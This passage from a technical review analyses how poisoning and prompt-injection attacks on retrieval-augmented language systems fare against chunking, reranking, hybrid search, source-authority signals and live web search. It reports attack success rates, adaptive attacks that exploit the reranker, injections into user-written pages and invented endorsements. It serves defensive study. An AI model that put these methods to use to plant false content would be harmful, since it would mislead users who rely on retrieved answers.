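where $\|$ joins the two texts and $g$ is a neural network. Every word of the question can affect how the network processes every word of the chunk, so it can pick up the difference between opening and closure. The drawback is that the network can compute nothing in advance. A corpus of a million chunks would need a million runs for each question, so systems run the cross-encoder only on the k chunks that the retriever has returned. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured the added delay at 120 milliseconds for a reranker with 22 million parameters and 340 milliseconds for one with 220 million.

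Many public cross-encoders were trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked the web passages that answer real search queries. A high score therefore means a chunk looks like the passages people marked as answers.

### From k candidates to m

Suppose a user asks what year the Severn Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1966, and an attacker wants the system to answer 1971. The retriever returns six chunks (k = 6), two of them planted by the attacker, and the system keeps three (m = 3). The ranks and scores below are made up.

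| Chunk | Dense rank | Cross-encoder score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text A: the question, then garbled words tuned to the retriever, with "1971" among them | 1 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Encyclopedia article on the bridge, with the year 1966 | 2 | 0.93 | 2 |
| Page about the newer crossing downstream, which opened in 1996 | 3 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Page about the tolls on the bridge | 4 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Planted text B: one plain sentence that the bridge opened in 1971 | 5 | 0.96 | 1 |
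| News story on the fiftieth anniversary, with the year 1966 | 6 | 0.88 | 3 |

Without the reranker, the final context contains planted text A, the encyclopedia article and the page about the other crossing. With it, the context contains planted text B, the encyclopedia article and the news story. Text B is more dangerous than text A because it states the false year clearly, but reranking also increases the number of chunks that give the correct year from one to two.

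The example also depends on k. If the retriever had returned only four chunks, neither planted text B nor the news story would have reached the reranker. A larger k gives the reranker more chunks to choose from, which helps any text, planted or legitimate, that answers the question well but ranks low by vector similarity.

### A drop from 88% to 13%

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports the largest effect from these stages. It compares four attacks on a system with only a retriever and a language model, and on one that also splits documents and reranks the chunks with a cross-encoder. Joint-GCG tunes its text jointly against the retriever and the language model, and RAG Paradox is a black-box attack. CRCP, the paper's own attack, looks for text that scores well with both the retriever and the reranker wherever the document is split. The table gives the ASRs with GPT-4o in both systems.

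| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% → 15% | 85% → 15% | 89% → 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

Results with the other five models were almost the same. In the full system, PoisonedRAG stayed between 12% and 17% for every model on every dataset. Since models as different as Vicuna-7B and DeepSeek-R1 gave such similar results, the cause probably lies in the steps before the model, and the planted text rarely reached it.

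Taken at face value, the table means that chunking and reranking remove most of the danger from ordinary planted passages. But the paper doesn't report N, k or m, so readers can't tell how many planted texts competed for how many places. It also doesn't report the length of the planted texts, which determines whether a splitter can break them up.

The example passage that Zou and colleagues print in PoisonedRAG has about 275 characters, including the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* used chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, which are much smaller than chunks of the same number of tokens, since 128 tokens come to roughly 500 characters. The paper's main comparison probably used 512 characters, because CRCP's 92% on NQ with GPT-4o matches its results at that size, while its results with smaller chunks lie between 70% and 88%. A 275-character passage fits into a 512-character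 chunk, so the splitter would not have cut it.

The paper's measure of damage suggests that the planted texts were longer than that. The *signal retention rate* is the similarity between the question and a document's best chunk, divided by the similarity between the question and the whole document. If the document fits into one chunk, the rate is 1. For PoisonedRAG, the median was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and, going by the reported difference, about 0.7 with 512-character chunks. At least half of the texts must therefore have been longer than 512 characters, which is nearly twice the length of the example from Zou and colleagues.

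Even the rate of 0.32 is unexpectedly low. A PoisonedRAG text begins with the target question, so its first 128 characters would normally contain the whole question and at most one or two dozen more words. That piece should be more similar to the question than the full text is, which would put the rate above 1. Either the planted texts had a different structure, or something else in the set-up lowered the similarity.

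The paper's explanation of its own attack also conflicts with its data. According to the text, the part of CRCP that raises the reranker's score matters most, because removing it cut the ASR from 92% to 56%. But in the ablation table, removing the part that keeps each chunk close to the topic of the question cut the ASR further, to 43%. That loss is 19 points in the text but 49 in the table. The loss from removing the part that guards against shifted cuts is 11 points in the text but 31 in the table. The text also puts the ASR at 91.5% or more for all weights on the reranker's score from 1 to 3, while the table has about 71% for a weight of 1.

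A smaller problem is that the scoring counts a reply as a successful attack even if it also contains the correct answer. In the system without chunking or reranking, PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% on NQ with GPT-4o, while 33% of the replies contained the correct answer. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the replies contained both answers.

The drop may still be real, since small chunks probably do make long planted documents less effective, and a reranker probably does give the fragments low scores. But the study doesn't appear to have tested the short passages behind the usual figure of five per question, so its 13% doesn't show how well those would work.

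The results on chunking style are more useful because they compare the same attack under two methods. In *early chunking*, the usual method, the encoder processes each chunk alone. In *late chunking*, the encoder processes the whole document first, and the system then averages the token vectors within each chunk, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, CRCP's ASR was 80–85% under early chunking and 70–77% under late chunking. With 512-character chunks, it was around 90% under both. Late chunking seems to weaken planted text a little by mixing in the text around it, but only when chunks are very small. It would do nothing against a planted page that contains only the attacker's own text.

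### Reordering without a cut

Hu and colleagues also tested a reranker, BGE-reranker-large. It lowered Confundo's ASR from 88% to 78% and barely changed that of the attack by Chang and colleagues, which was 54% without the reranker and 55% with it. Both changes are far smaller than a 75-point drop. Hu and colleagues say the effect was small because the order of the chunks hardly changes the model's answer. If only the order changed, the model read the same three chunks with or without the reranker, and the test leaves out the cut to the final context, where a reranker can help or hurt an attacker most.

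A test by another group shows how much context size matters. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted single documents in the style of Confundo and gave the model all ten retrieved passages, with no reranker. Without a defence, the ASR averaged 27.5% over five datasets and was only 8.2% on NQ. Some of the difference from 88% comes from scoring. Yu and colleagues counted only answers that endorsed the false claim, while Hu and colleagues counted any answer that contained it. The samples were also small (50 questions per dataset), and other runs of the undefended system on NQ gave 4% and 14%. The choice of model mattered even more, with GPT-4o reaching 38% on NQ.

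Still, a planted passage is much weaker among ten passages than among three. If a reranker scored it highly and the system then cut the ten to three, the cut would remove most of the clean text that was limiting the attack.

### Hybrid retrieval and a direct measure of exposure

A planted text has to do well with whatever first search the system uses, and many production systems use two. *Hybrid retrieval* combines a dense retriever with a keyword search, usually BM25, which scores a document $d$ by the words it shares with the question:

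$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(\kappa+1)}{f(t,d)+\kappa\,\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rare words, $|d|$ is the length of the document and $L$ is the average length. The constants $\kappa$ and $b$ are commonly 1.5 and 0.75. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With $\kappa = 1.5$, five occurrences in a document of average length count 1.9 times as much as one.

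A common way to merge the two lists is to give each document $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each list and add them up. A planted text tuned to the dense retriever might rank first there and 40th in the keyword search, which gives it $1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026$ points. A legitimate page in fifth place on both lists gets $2/65 = 0.031$, so it ranks higher. A PoisonedRAG passage that repeats the question word for word may come first on both lists and get 0.033. Hybrid retrieval should therefore be more effective against text that relies on one encoder's quirks than against text that shares the question's wording.

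Qian measured hybrid retrieval and reranking separately and together. The attack plants one document per question. It edits a relevant passage so that the Contriever retriever ranks it highly while the wording stays fluent, then adds a sentence with the false claim. The tests used 3,452 questions from NQ and a corpus of 361,000 passages. The reranker was the small MiniLM-L6-v2. Llama-2-7B answered from the top five passages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the claim. The last column divides the attack success rate (ASR) by the share of questions with the planted text in the top five. If the attack never works without the planted text in the top five, this is the success rate on the questions where the text was there.

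| System | Planted text in top ten | Planted text in top five | ASR | Conditional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

The last column hardly changes. Hybrid retrieval and reranking lowered the ASR by keeping the planted text out of the final five. When the text did get in, the attack succeeded about as often as before. An operator could therefore estimate the effect of these stages by measuring only how often planted text reaches the final five, which takes less work than judging answers.

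Reranking lowered this attack's ASR by about 11 points, and both stages together lowered it by 16. Larger rerankers filtered out slightly more, with the planted text in the top ten for 68.9% of questions with a 33-million-parameter model and 68.4% with a 220-million-parameter model. The reranker must have worked on a list of more than ten passages, since reordering ten can't change which ten they are, but the main text doesn't give the list's length. The length affects the result because a longer list has more unpoisoned passages that can outrank the planted one.

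A loss of this size raises the required budget only modestly. If two planted texts each had a 62.4% chance of reaching the final five behind the reranker, and the chances were independent, at least one would get there for 86% of the questions, compared with 77% for a single text without the reranker. The chances are not independent in practice, because a question with many good honest pages is hard for every planted text, so 86% is an overestimate. Even so, a second text probably makes up for most of the loss from the reranker, as long as it differs enough from the first to pass the duplicate filter.

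### Attackers who know the reranker

The figures above come from text written without accounting for the reranker. Qian then let the attack use the score of MiniLM-L6-v2, the defender's reranker. The planted text reached the top ten for 79.4% of questions, up from 73.2%, and the ASR rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. This recovered over half of the exposure lost to reranking and about two-fifths of the lost ASR. The attack recovered less against hybrid retrieval and reranking together, where the share in the top ten rose from 67.3% to 71.6% and the ASR from 41.5% to 44.1%. There is less room to adjust a text that has to satisfy an encoder, a keyword search and a reranker at once and still read fluently.

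The extra work for the adaptive attack raised the time per document from 15 minutes to 42, or to 51 with hybrid retrieval as well. That is no obstacle for an attacker with a few target questions. Qian did not run the adaptive attack against the larger rerankers, which had filtered out more under the original attack. An outsider also wouldn't normally know which reranker a company uses.

CRCP, which kept its ASR of around 90%, also depends on some knowledge of the reranker. In the main setting of *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, the attacker has open models from the same architecture family as the victim's retriever and reranker or, failing that, can query the reranker for scores. The paper also reports that a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO is a good enough substitute. This is plausible because public rerankers often share this training data and should score many texts alike. Keeping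 the reranker's name secret therefore gives limited protection.

The two adaptive results are hard to compare. CRCP apparently lost nothing to chunking and reranking, while Qian's attack recovered only part of its loss. Qian reports a corpus size, a context size and a number of planted texts, and that result is also less surprising.

Against the TrustRAG defence, CRCP reached 69% on NQ with GPT-4o, and against SeCon-RAG it reached 78%. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* attributes this to CRCP needing only one passage at the top of the reranked list, which leaves the cluster filter no group to remove. Reranking and duplicate filtering thus both push the attacker towards a single well-made text.

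### When the reranker is a language model

Some systems rerank with a general language model instead of a cross-encoder. The model gets the question and all the candidates in one prompt and returns them in a new order. Unlike a cross-encoder, which only outputs a score, it can follow instructions, including any in a planted text.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven prompt-injection attacks on a system that recommends products from Amazon listings. For each query, the attacker edited one existing listing to get its product recommended. The retriever returned ten listings, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model then read the top five and recommended three products. In the results here, the attacked listing ranked last of the ten before the edit, so it would otherwise have missed the top five.

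Yin and colleagues first added only the reranker, keeping the ten candidates fixed. It moved the listings from all seven attacks up the list. When the model read all ten reranked listings, the average success rate was 16.5 points higher than without a reranker. Keeping only the top five reduced that gain by 4.6 points. TAP, in which a language model keeps refining the injected text, lost 17 points from the cut because its listings often ranked sixth to tenth, while an attack with a fixed instruction to abandon the task lost only half a point.

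Putting the edited listings back into the full corpus and rerunning the search changed the results. The table shows the results with a dense retriever. Both versions of CORE have a language model write text that argues for the product, one as a review and one as a chain of reasons.

| Attack | In the ten candidates | In the final five | Among the three recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 68.0% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
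| TAP | 87.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE, review | 95.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| CORE, reasons | 98.5% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| Three attacks with gradient-tuned tokens | 75.5–79.5% | 3.5–6.5% | 1.0–1.5% |

The fixed instruction had been among the strongest attacks on the reranker, but it is unrelated to the product, so adding it made the listing a worse match for the query. Nearly a third of these listings never reached the reranker. The tuned tokens failed mostly at the cut to the final context. They had been optimised to sway the model that writes the answer, and the reranker used the same model, Qwen3-8B, for a different task.

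For the first four attacks, the model recommended the product in 69–90% of the cases where the listing made the final five. As with Qian's attack, most of the difference in success between attacks comes from how often the listing reached the final five.

The finding that reranking helps attackers calls for some caution. Yin and colleagues tested only one reranker, Qwen3-8B, and chose it partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable. The model also favoured attacks late in its input. Moving an edited listing from sixth place to tenth made it more likely to finish in the top three, so a test that starts from tenth place makes the promotion look larger. The attacks also differ from planted facts, because a recommendation has no correct answer that the other four listings could supply, whereas honest passages about a bridge would all give the same year.

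On the 55 queries tested with both BM25 and dense retrieval, the choice of first search made little difference except for CORE with reasons. Dense retrieval put that attack's listing into the final five about 20 percentage points more often than BM25 did. Its text repeats the query several times, and an attack of that kind can benefit from the same retrieval step that filters out the others.

### Why the results differ

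In these tests, reranking did the most harm to text tuned to a different model. Qian's documents, tuned to Contriever, reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions with that retriever but only 57–73% with five others, including two commercial ones. A cross-encoder is another model the text wasn't tuned to, so it should also rank such text lower. The gradient-tuned attacks on product listings are an extreme case, because the added tokens give readers little useful information about the product.

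Text that plainly answers the question doesn't depend on any one model to rank well. The CORE texts kept most of their exposure through all the stages, and Confundo's texts, which state the false answer two or three times in short sentences, lost at most ten points to a reranker. PoisonedRAG passages should also hold up, because they answer the question directly and cross-encoders have learned to score that highly. The 13% in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* is therefore hard to accept for short passages, unless chunking had already broken the text. GRADA's graph-based reranking does work against such passages, but by penalising closeness to the question, which an ordinary cross-encoder rewards.

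With the usual budget of five planted passages, the effect of reranking probably depends on how many legitimate pages answer the question well. If there are two dozen, a cross-encoder ranks several of them alongside the planted passages, and the attacker needs more or better texts to fill the final context. If there is only one, the planted passages are the next best answers, and the cross-encoder moves them above pages that only share the topic.

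A cross-encoder does not penalize a passage for being false. Its training labels record whether a passage answers a query, and a passage that gives 1971 as a bridge's opening year answers the question as directly as one that gives 1966. Two sentences that differ only in the year should therefore get nearly the same score. A reranker built on a large language model may have learned some well-known facts and might score the correct year slightly higher for a famous bridge. None of these papers measured that, and the reranker would have no such knowledge of a company's internal documents or last week's news. A system needs information from outside the text, such as who published it, to choose between two equally relevant passages that disagree.

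## Weighting sources by authority

Writing a convincing false answer is easier than getting a trusted website to publish it. A web search engine records which site each text came from, so it can rank an established encyclopedia above a newly registered domain, even if the new domain's page matches the question better.

### Links, quality scores and spam rules

PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the 1990s, scores a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if the linking page has a high score itself, and each page divides its influence among all its links. For a web of $T$ pages, the score of page $p$ is

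$$r(p)=\frac{1-\beta}{T}+\beta\sum_{u\to p}\frac{r(u)}{n_u}$$

The sum runs over every page $u$ that links to $p$, and $n_u$ is the number of links on page $u$. The value of $\beta$ is usually 0.85. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average is $1/T$. A new page with no incoming links gets $0.15/T$, or 15% of the average.

The plain formula is easy to cheat. If one person runs 1,000 pages, and 999 of them link only to a main page that links back to them all, the main page scores about 460 times the average even with no links from outside. One remedy is to divide the $1-\beta$ share among a few trusted pages instead of all pages, so that an isolated group of pages scores zero, whatever its size.

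Google's current version may work more like this. The US Department of Justice published notes of remarks by a Google search engineer as evidence in its antitrust case against the company. The notes describe PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source and as one input to a broader quality score, which is "largely static and largely related to the site rather than the query". Google can therefore compute most of that score before anyone searches and combine it with relevance when it ranks the results. Other notes from the department mention more than 100 raw signals and a later step that reorders results already selected.

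Google's public guide to its ranking systems confirms that PageRank is still part of core ranking. Other systems in the guide favour authoritative pages, filter out spam and demote sites that receive many valid removal requests, for example over copyright or defamation. The guide gives no weights. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, a summary of the trial evidence, calls page quality "incredibly important", which is too vague to use in calculating a poisoning budget. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that statements in the court documents may not describe Google Search today.

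Whether an authority score keeps a planted page from outranking an official one can depend on the score's weight. Suppose a system ranks pages by $s+\lambda a$, where $s$ is similarity, $a$ is authority and $\lambda$ is the weight on authority. A planted page has a similarity of 0.82 and an authority of 0.1, while an official page has 0.78 and 0.9. The official page ranks first only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The weight probably also varies by question, since Google's guide describes systems that prefer fresh pages for recent events.

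Company systems that search internal documents usually have too few links for this kind of scoring. Operators can instead use an *allow-list* of sources that the system may read. The system can apply the list during indexing, so that nothing else enters the corpus, or as a filter on each search. A passage outside the list has no chance of exposure, however many copies the attacker plants. But the system treats a passage planted in a listed source like everything else there, so the protection depends on who can edit the listed sources. A wiki open to 5,000 employees offers much less protection than a policy folder with two editors.

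### Counting sources instead of passages

Benchmarks leave out these authority signals. The planted passages in the PoisonedRAG experiments had no site, author or incoming links, so the attacker could add a fifth passage just by writing it.

An attacker who puts five passages on one site may not get all five into web search results. According to Google's guide, its results generally include no more than two pages from the same site, with exceptions when more are especially relevant, and subdomains usually count as part of the main site. If an assistant took its five passages from five Google results under this limit, an attacker would need at least three sites to fill the context, and all three would have to outrank the legitimate pages.

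It makes more sense to count the sources an attacker can write to, and then the passages the system will accept from each. Adding passages takes much less effort than gaining more sources with a good reputation. Building up a new site normally takes time, although a BBC test with a personal website got results quickly. Adding text to a site that already ranks well is often easier.

### Text on a page that already ranks

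Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this approach, which they call WARP, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches and writes a long report with citations. The study used three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all with Google results and GPT-4o-mini as the language model, rather than the commercial assistants that most people use.

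An attacker can't predict which searches an agent will run, because the agent words them itself, but the same pages kept coming up for different questions. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users create the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had a page from one of these sites that appeared for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic.

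The researchers chose the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for each topic. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its search snippet, recommending an invented product or business. They changed nothing on the live web, and the attack had no effect if the search didn't return the page. In another version, they did the same to the snippets of the three most often retrieved pages.

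| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One altered page** | | | |
| Exposure | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Invented name in the report, after exposure | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Invented name in the report, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| **Three altered pages** | | | |
| Exposure | 66% | 88% | 79% |
| Invented name in the report, after exposure | 62% | 52% | 42% |
| Invented name in the report, all runs | 41% | 46% | 33% |

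The most widely quoted result, 38–51%, counts only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, the figure is 22–37%. The paper's abstract describes 38–51% as a citation rate, but in the results section it is the rate at which reports mentioned the invented name. Reports cited the altered page in 60–100% of the runs in which the agent retrieved it.

Tripling the number of pages raised the overall rate by only 9–11 points. At least one of the three pages appeared in Co-STORM's searches in 66% of runs, compared with the 94% expected if each had an independent 61% chance of appearing. The second and third pages appeared less often than the first, and probably for many of the same questions. On weight-loss supplements, the agents retrieved almost no recurring user-written pages, so the attacker had nowhere to put the text.

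Altering more pages can make the attack less effective. In a third version, the researchers altered every result from one section of a site, such as a subreddit (a Reddit forum on a single subject). Exposure in OmniThink rose to 86%, but the invented name appeared in only 20% of its reports, compared with 33% for three altered pages. OmniThink keeps only the text most similar to each section of its report, which may explain why the attack affected it less than the other two.

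The short snippets helped the attacker. Reddit blocks the agents' ordinary page requests, so the agents saw only about 25 words of each Reddit page in the search results, and the added text made up about a third of each altered snippet. Zhang and colleagues also tried full Reddit threads from an archive, adding about 130 words to the end of each of three threads. The planted text was then 0.5–3.9% of everything retrieved, and the invented name still appeared in 30–53% of reports after exposure.

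The topics probably made the attack look more effective than it would be on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose subjects where people often rely on forum advice and where manipulation could be profitable. On a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 22% of questions and recommended the invented compound in 10% of its reports. As with the product listings in the reranking tests, an invented name also doesn't have to displace a correct answer, so a report that lists a fake restaurant beside four real ones counts as a success. After exposure to the altered text, the agents mentioned a fake roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

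Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial agents without publishing false text, so they looked at what those agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research, or three of 748. Agents can read pages without citing them, so user-written sites may make up a larger share of what they read. Still, the gap suggests that the sources used differ greatly between products and that a budget measured on one may be useless for another.

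Blocking user-written sites completely stops WARP on those sites. When the researchers blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, the agent used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score for its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This loss is very small, although the abstract says blocking degrades the reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that their quality measures are too insensitive to detect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurant tips. The block-list is looser than an allow-list, since a small forum outside the eight sites would not be blocked.

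### Edits that moderators remove

WARP assumes that the added text stays online until a search engine has indexed it, but did not test how long the text would last under moderation. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, but this figure applies to copies downloaded to train models, not to live search.

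Wikipedia publishes these copies twice a month. Each takes nearly a day to make, and at the time, articles were copied in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article was copied would stay in that copy even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. For each article, the estimate combines the chance that the edit arrives in time with the chance that nobody reverts it before the article is copied. The researchers based it on 18 months of real edit records and made no edits themselves. They called it conservative, but it leaves out the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone editing on that scale. For 35 Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

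The estimate still has some bearing on RAG systems that retrieve from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, like the 2018 one in the PoisonedRAG tests. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about fifteen edits for each one that ends up in the copy. The paper that reported the estimate proposed copying the articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could catch more vandalism.

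For live search, the speed of reversion matters more. In the same records, editors reverted about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, although about a third took more than an hour. These figures include only edits that somebody noticed. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undetected for over a decade. A plausible sentence in a rarely read article is harder to notice than vandalism, which is usually obvious. A search engine may also keep showing a deleted sentence until it visits the page again.

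Moderation on Reddit varies from forum to forum. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread in r/biohackers that appeared to come from an ordinary user with a health question. After people had replied, the poster added a link to an app, and a moderator eventually deleted the thread. The forum had already banned all discussion of peptides because sellers were posting so much fake content. Reddit told 404 Media that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human. Neither the article nor Reddit's statement gives the share of planted comments that survive, which is needed to estimate an attacker's budget. If a quarter survived long enough to be indexed, an attacker would have to plant four comments on average for each one indexed.

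### Claims of authority inside the text

An attacker without access to a respected source can write a passage that claims the backing of one. AuthChain, the single-document attack by Chang and colleagues, adds a recent date and an invented endorsement from a suitable institution to the false answer. The rest of the passage covers every element of the question so that the retriever ranks the passage highly.

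Chang and colleagues tested the parts of AuthChain separately, with one planted passage per question and five passages in the context. On NQ, passages with only the authority part reached the context for 65% of questions, and the average ASR over six models was 55%, so the attack succeeded about 85% of the time when the passage was retrieved. A single PoisonedRAG passage reached the context for 97% of questions, but its ASR was only 56%, or 58% when retrieved. This comparison probably overstates the authority text's advantage, because the questions for which it was retrieved may have had fewer good competing passages. The full AuthChain passage had both advantages, reaching the context for 94% of questions with an average ASR of 78%.

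Another test used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without retrieved text. The researchers replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a false one, then compared these documents with versions that also had authority text. The table shows the average ASR over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Share of documents with the correct answer | False answer only | With authority text |
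|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |

Authority text made the most difference when the planted documents were outnumbered. A reranker or source filter would normally leave an attacker's documents outnumbered, so an invented endorsement could undo some of the protection these defenses provide. But the authority text also repeats the false answer, which may account for part of the gain. The effect may also vary by model. *DenialRAG* compared AuthChain and three other published single-document attacks with its own on eight models, and no attack was the strongest on all of them.

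An invented endorsement doesn't change a site's reputation, so a search engine that relies on links and site quality would give the page the same source score with or without it. AuthChain's tests had no such score, so its ASRs apply only to passages that have already got past the search engine. Authority claims in the text mainly make an attack more likely to succeed once the passage is retrieved, while a well-ranked site makes the passage more likely to be retrieved.

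### Whether language models weigh the source themselves

Even if planted text gets into the context, a model could discount it because it comes from a weak source. Zhang told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article "almost the same". WARP did not directly compare the two kinds of source, and a controlled study from the same year partly contradicts him.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, and each had a label naming an invented source. The researchers measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and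 accounts with more followers.

When the same social media account supplied its table twice, all the models switched to preferring it over the government source, with an average shift of 30 points. Two different accounts with identical tables produced a similar shift of 34 points. When both accounts were listed above a single table, the shift was only six points, and the models still preferred the government source. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered much more than the number of sources behind it.

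This makes deduplication more important than the PoisonedRAG results suggested. A filter that merges identical texts would remove the repetition in this experiment, and the model might then favor a government page over a planted one. Schuster and colleagues did not test paraphrases, which an attacker would use. They also used a forced choice between two answers, with no reasoning and no real sources, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to current assistants.

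Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it for most models. Extra training worked better. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the original preference for better sources.

A model can use a source label only if the system gives it one. Some systems pass on only the text, so the model has to infer the source's authority from style and content. An attacker can forge a label that comes from the text itself, so the label is useful only if the system takes it from the address where it found the page. Even then, a comment on a respected site needs a different label from an article by the site's staff.

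Judging sources by content alone doesn't work well either. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which one of four sources disagreed with the other three about an estimate. The dissenter described its method, with statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for 2,400 people. On a scale from 0 (the model followed the other three sources) to 1 (it followed the dissenter), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and 0.48.

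The models could often catch the error. Opus 4.5 identified the problem every time when it reviewed the claim with the narrow margin by itself. In the conversation, it questioned the number in 15% of cases and still endorsed the source in most of those. Technical jargon from the wrong field, unlike some other shows of expertise, gave the source almost no influence.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts can't fix this, because models that became more sceptical of impossible statistics also became more sceptical of valid ones, but their results are a little more encouraging. When the prompt told Opus 4.5 to check whether the statistics were consistent, its score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics but only 0.05 for valid ones. With a checklist of the exact errors, GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. However, the same checklist made the two open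 models, Qwen and OLMo, rely more on the impossible numbers. No operator would know the errors in advance, either.

Asking a model to rate its sources first has had little effect so far. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b judged the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The experiment had no attacker, so it can't show how the ratings would hold up against text with an invented endorsement.

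## Retrieval from the live web

The benchmarks send the user's question, word for word, into a single search of a fixed corpus. An assistant with web search writes its own queries, often several, and sends them to a search engine whose index changes all the time. In the reranking tests, attacks failed mostly because the planted text never reached the model, and live web search has more points where that can happen.

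### From the question to the pages read

The assistant first turns the question into one or more search queries. For each query, the search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a *snippet*, a short piece of text about the page. The language model reads these and may open some of the pages. It then either answers or searches again with new queries based on what it has read.

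A page can't appear in search results until the search engine has indexed it. The engine has to find the address, usually through a link from a page it already knows or a request from the site's owner, then fetch the page and decide whether to store it. This can take minutes for a large news site and weeks for a new site that nobody links to, and some pages never get in. In benchmarks, researchers skip this delay by putting the planted passages straight into the corpus.

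An indexed page can still rank too low to reach the model, especially if its site is new. The test systems in this section gave the model only five or ten results per search.

The model may also leave a page unopened. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured this with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on hard questions and a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned five results, shown as titles with 500-character previews, and the model could open any of them. When the researchers put a page with the correct answer at the top of the first list, the models opened a page that settled the question in only 36–46% of runs, compared with 8–32% when the search ran normally. Each figure comes from 25 or 26 questions and could be off by almost 20 points, but the models clearly often left even the top result unopened.

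In a larger test with 100 questions per model, listing 20 results instead of five raised the share of correct documents in the results by 8.6 percentage points. But the share of runs in which the model opened a correct document hardly changed.

These pages were honest, but a planted page can avoid the problem. A passage as short as the example that Zou and colleagues print would easily fit in a 500-character preview, so the model could read the whole false claim without opening the page. Agents in the WARP tests picked up invented names from search snippets in much the same way. On the real web, however, the search engine often chooses the snippet text, so the attacker only partly controls what the model sees.

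Even when the model opens a page, it may not see the end of it. Pagadala and colleagues cut every page at 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words. With that limit, the model would see a comment near the top of a long forum thread but not one at the bottom.

### Queries the attacker did not foresee

Zou and colleagues wrote their planted passages for the exact wording of each target question. To test other wordings, they had GPT-4 rephrase every question in five ways, and the system searched for and answered the new versions while the planted passages stayed the same. In a separate test, they used ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and searching and writes its own queries. All the figures are for the black-box attack.

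| | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with the original question | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| ASR with rephrased questions | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| Context slots taken, original question | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Context slots taken, rephrased questions | 83% | 100% | 70% |
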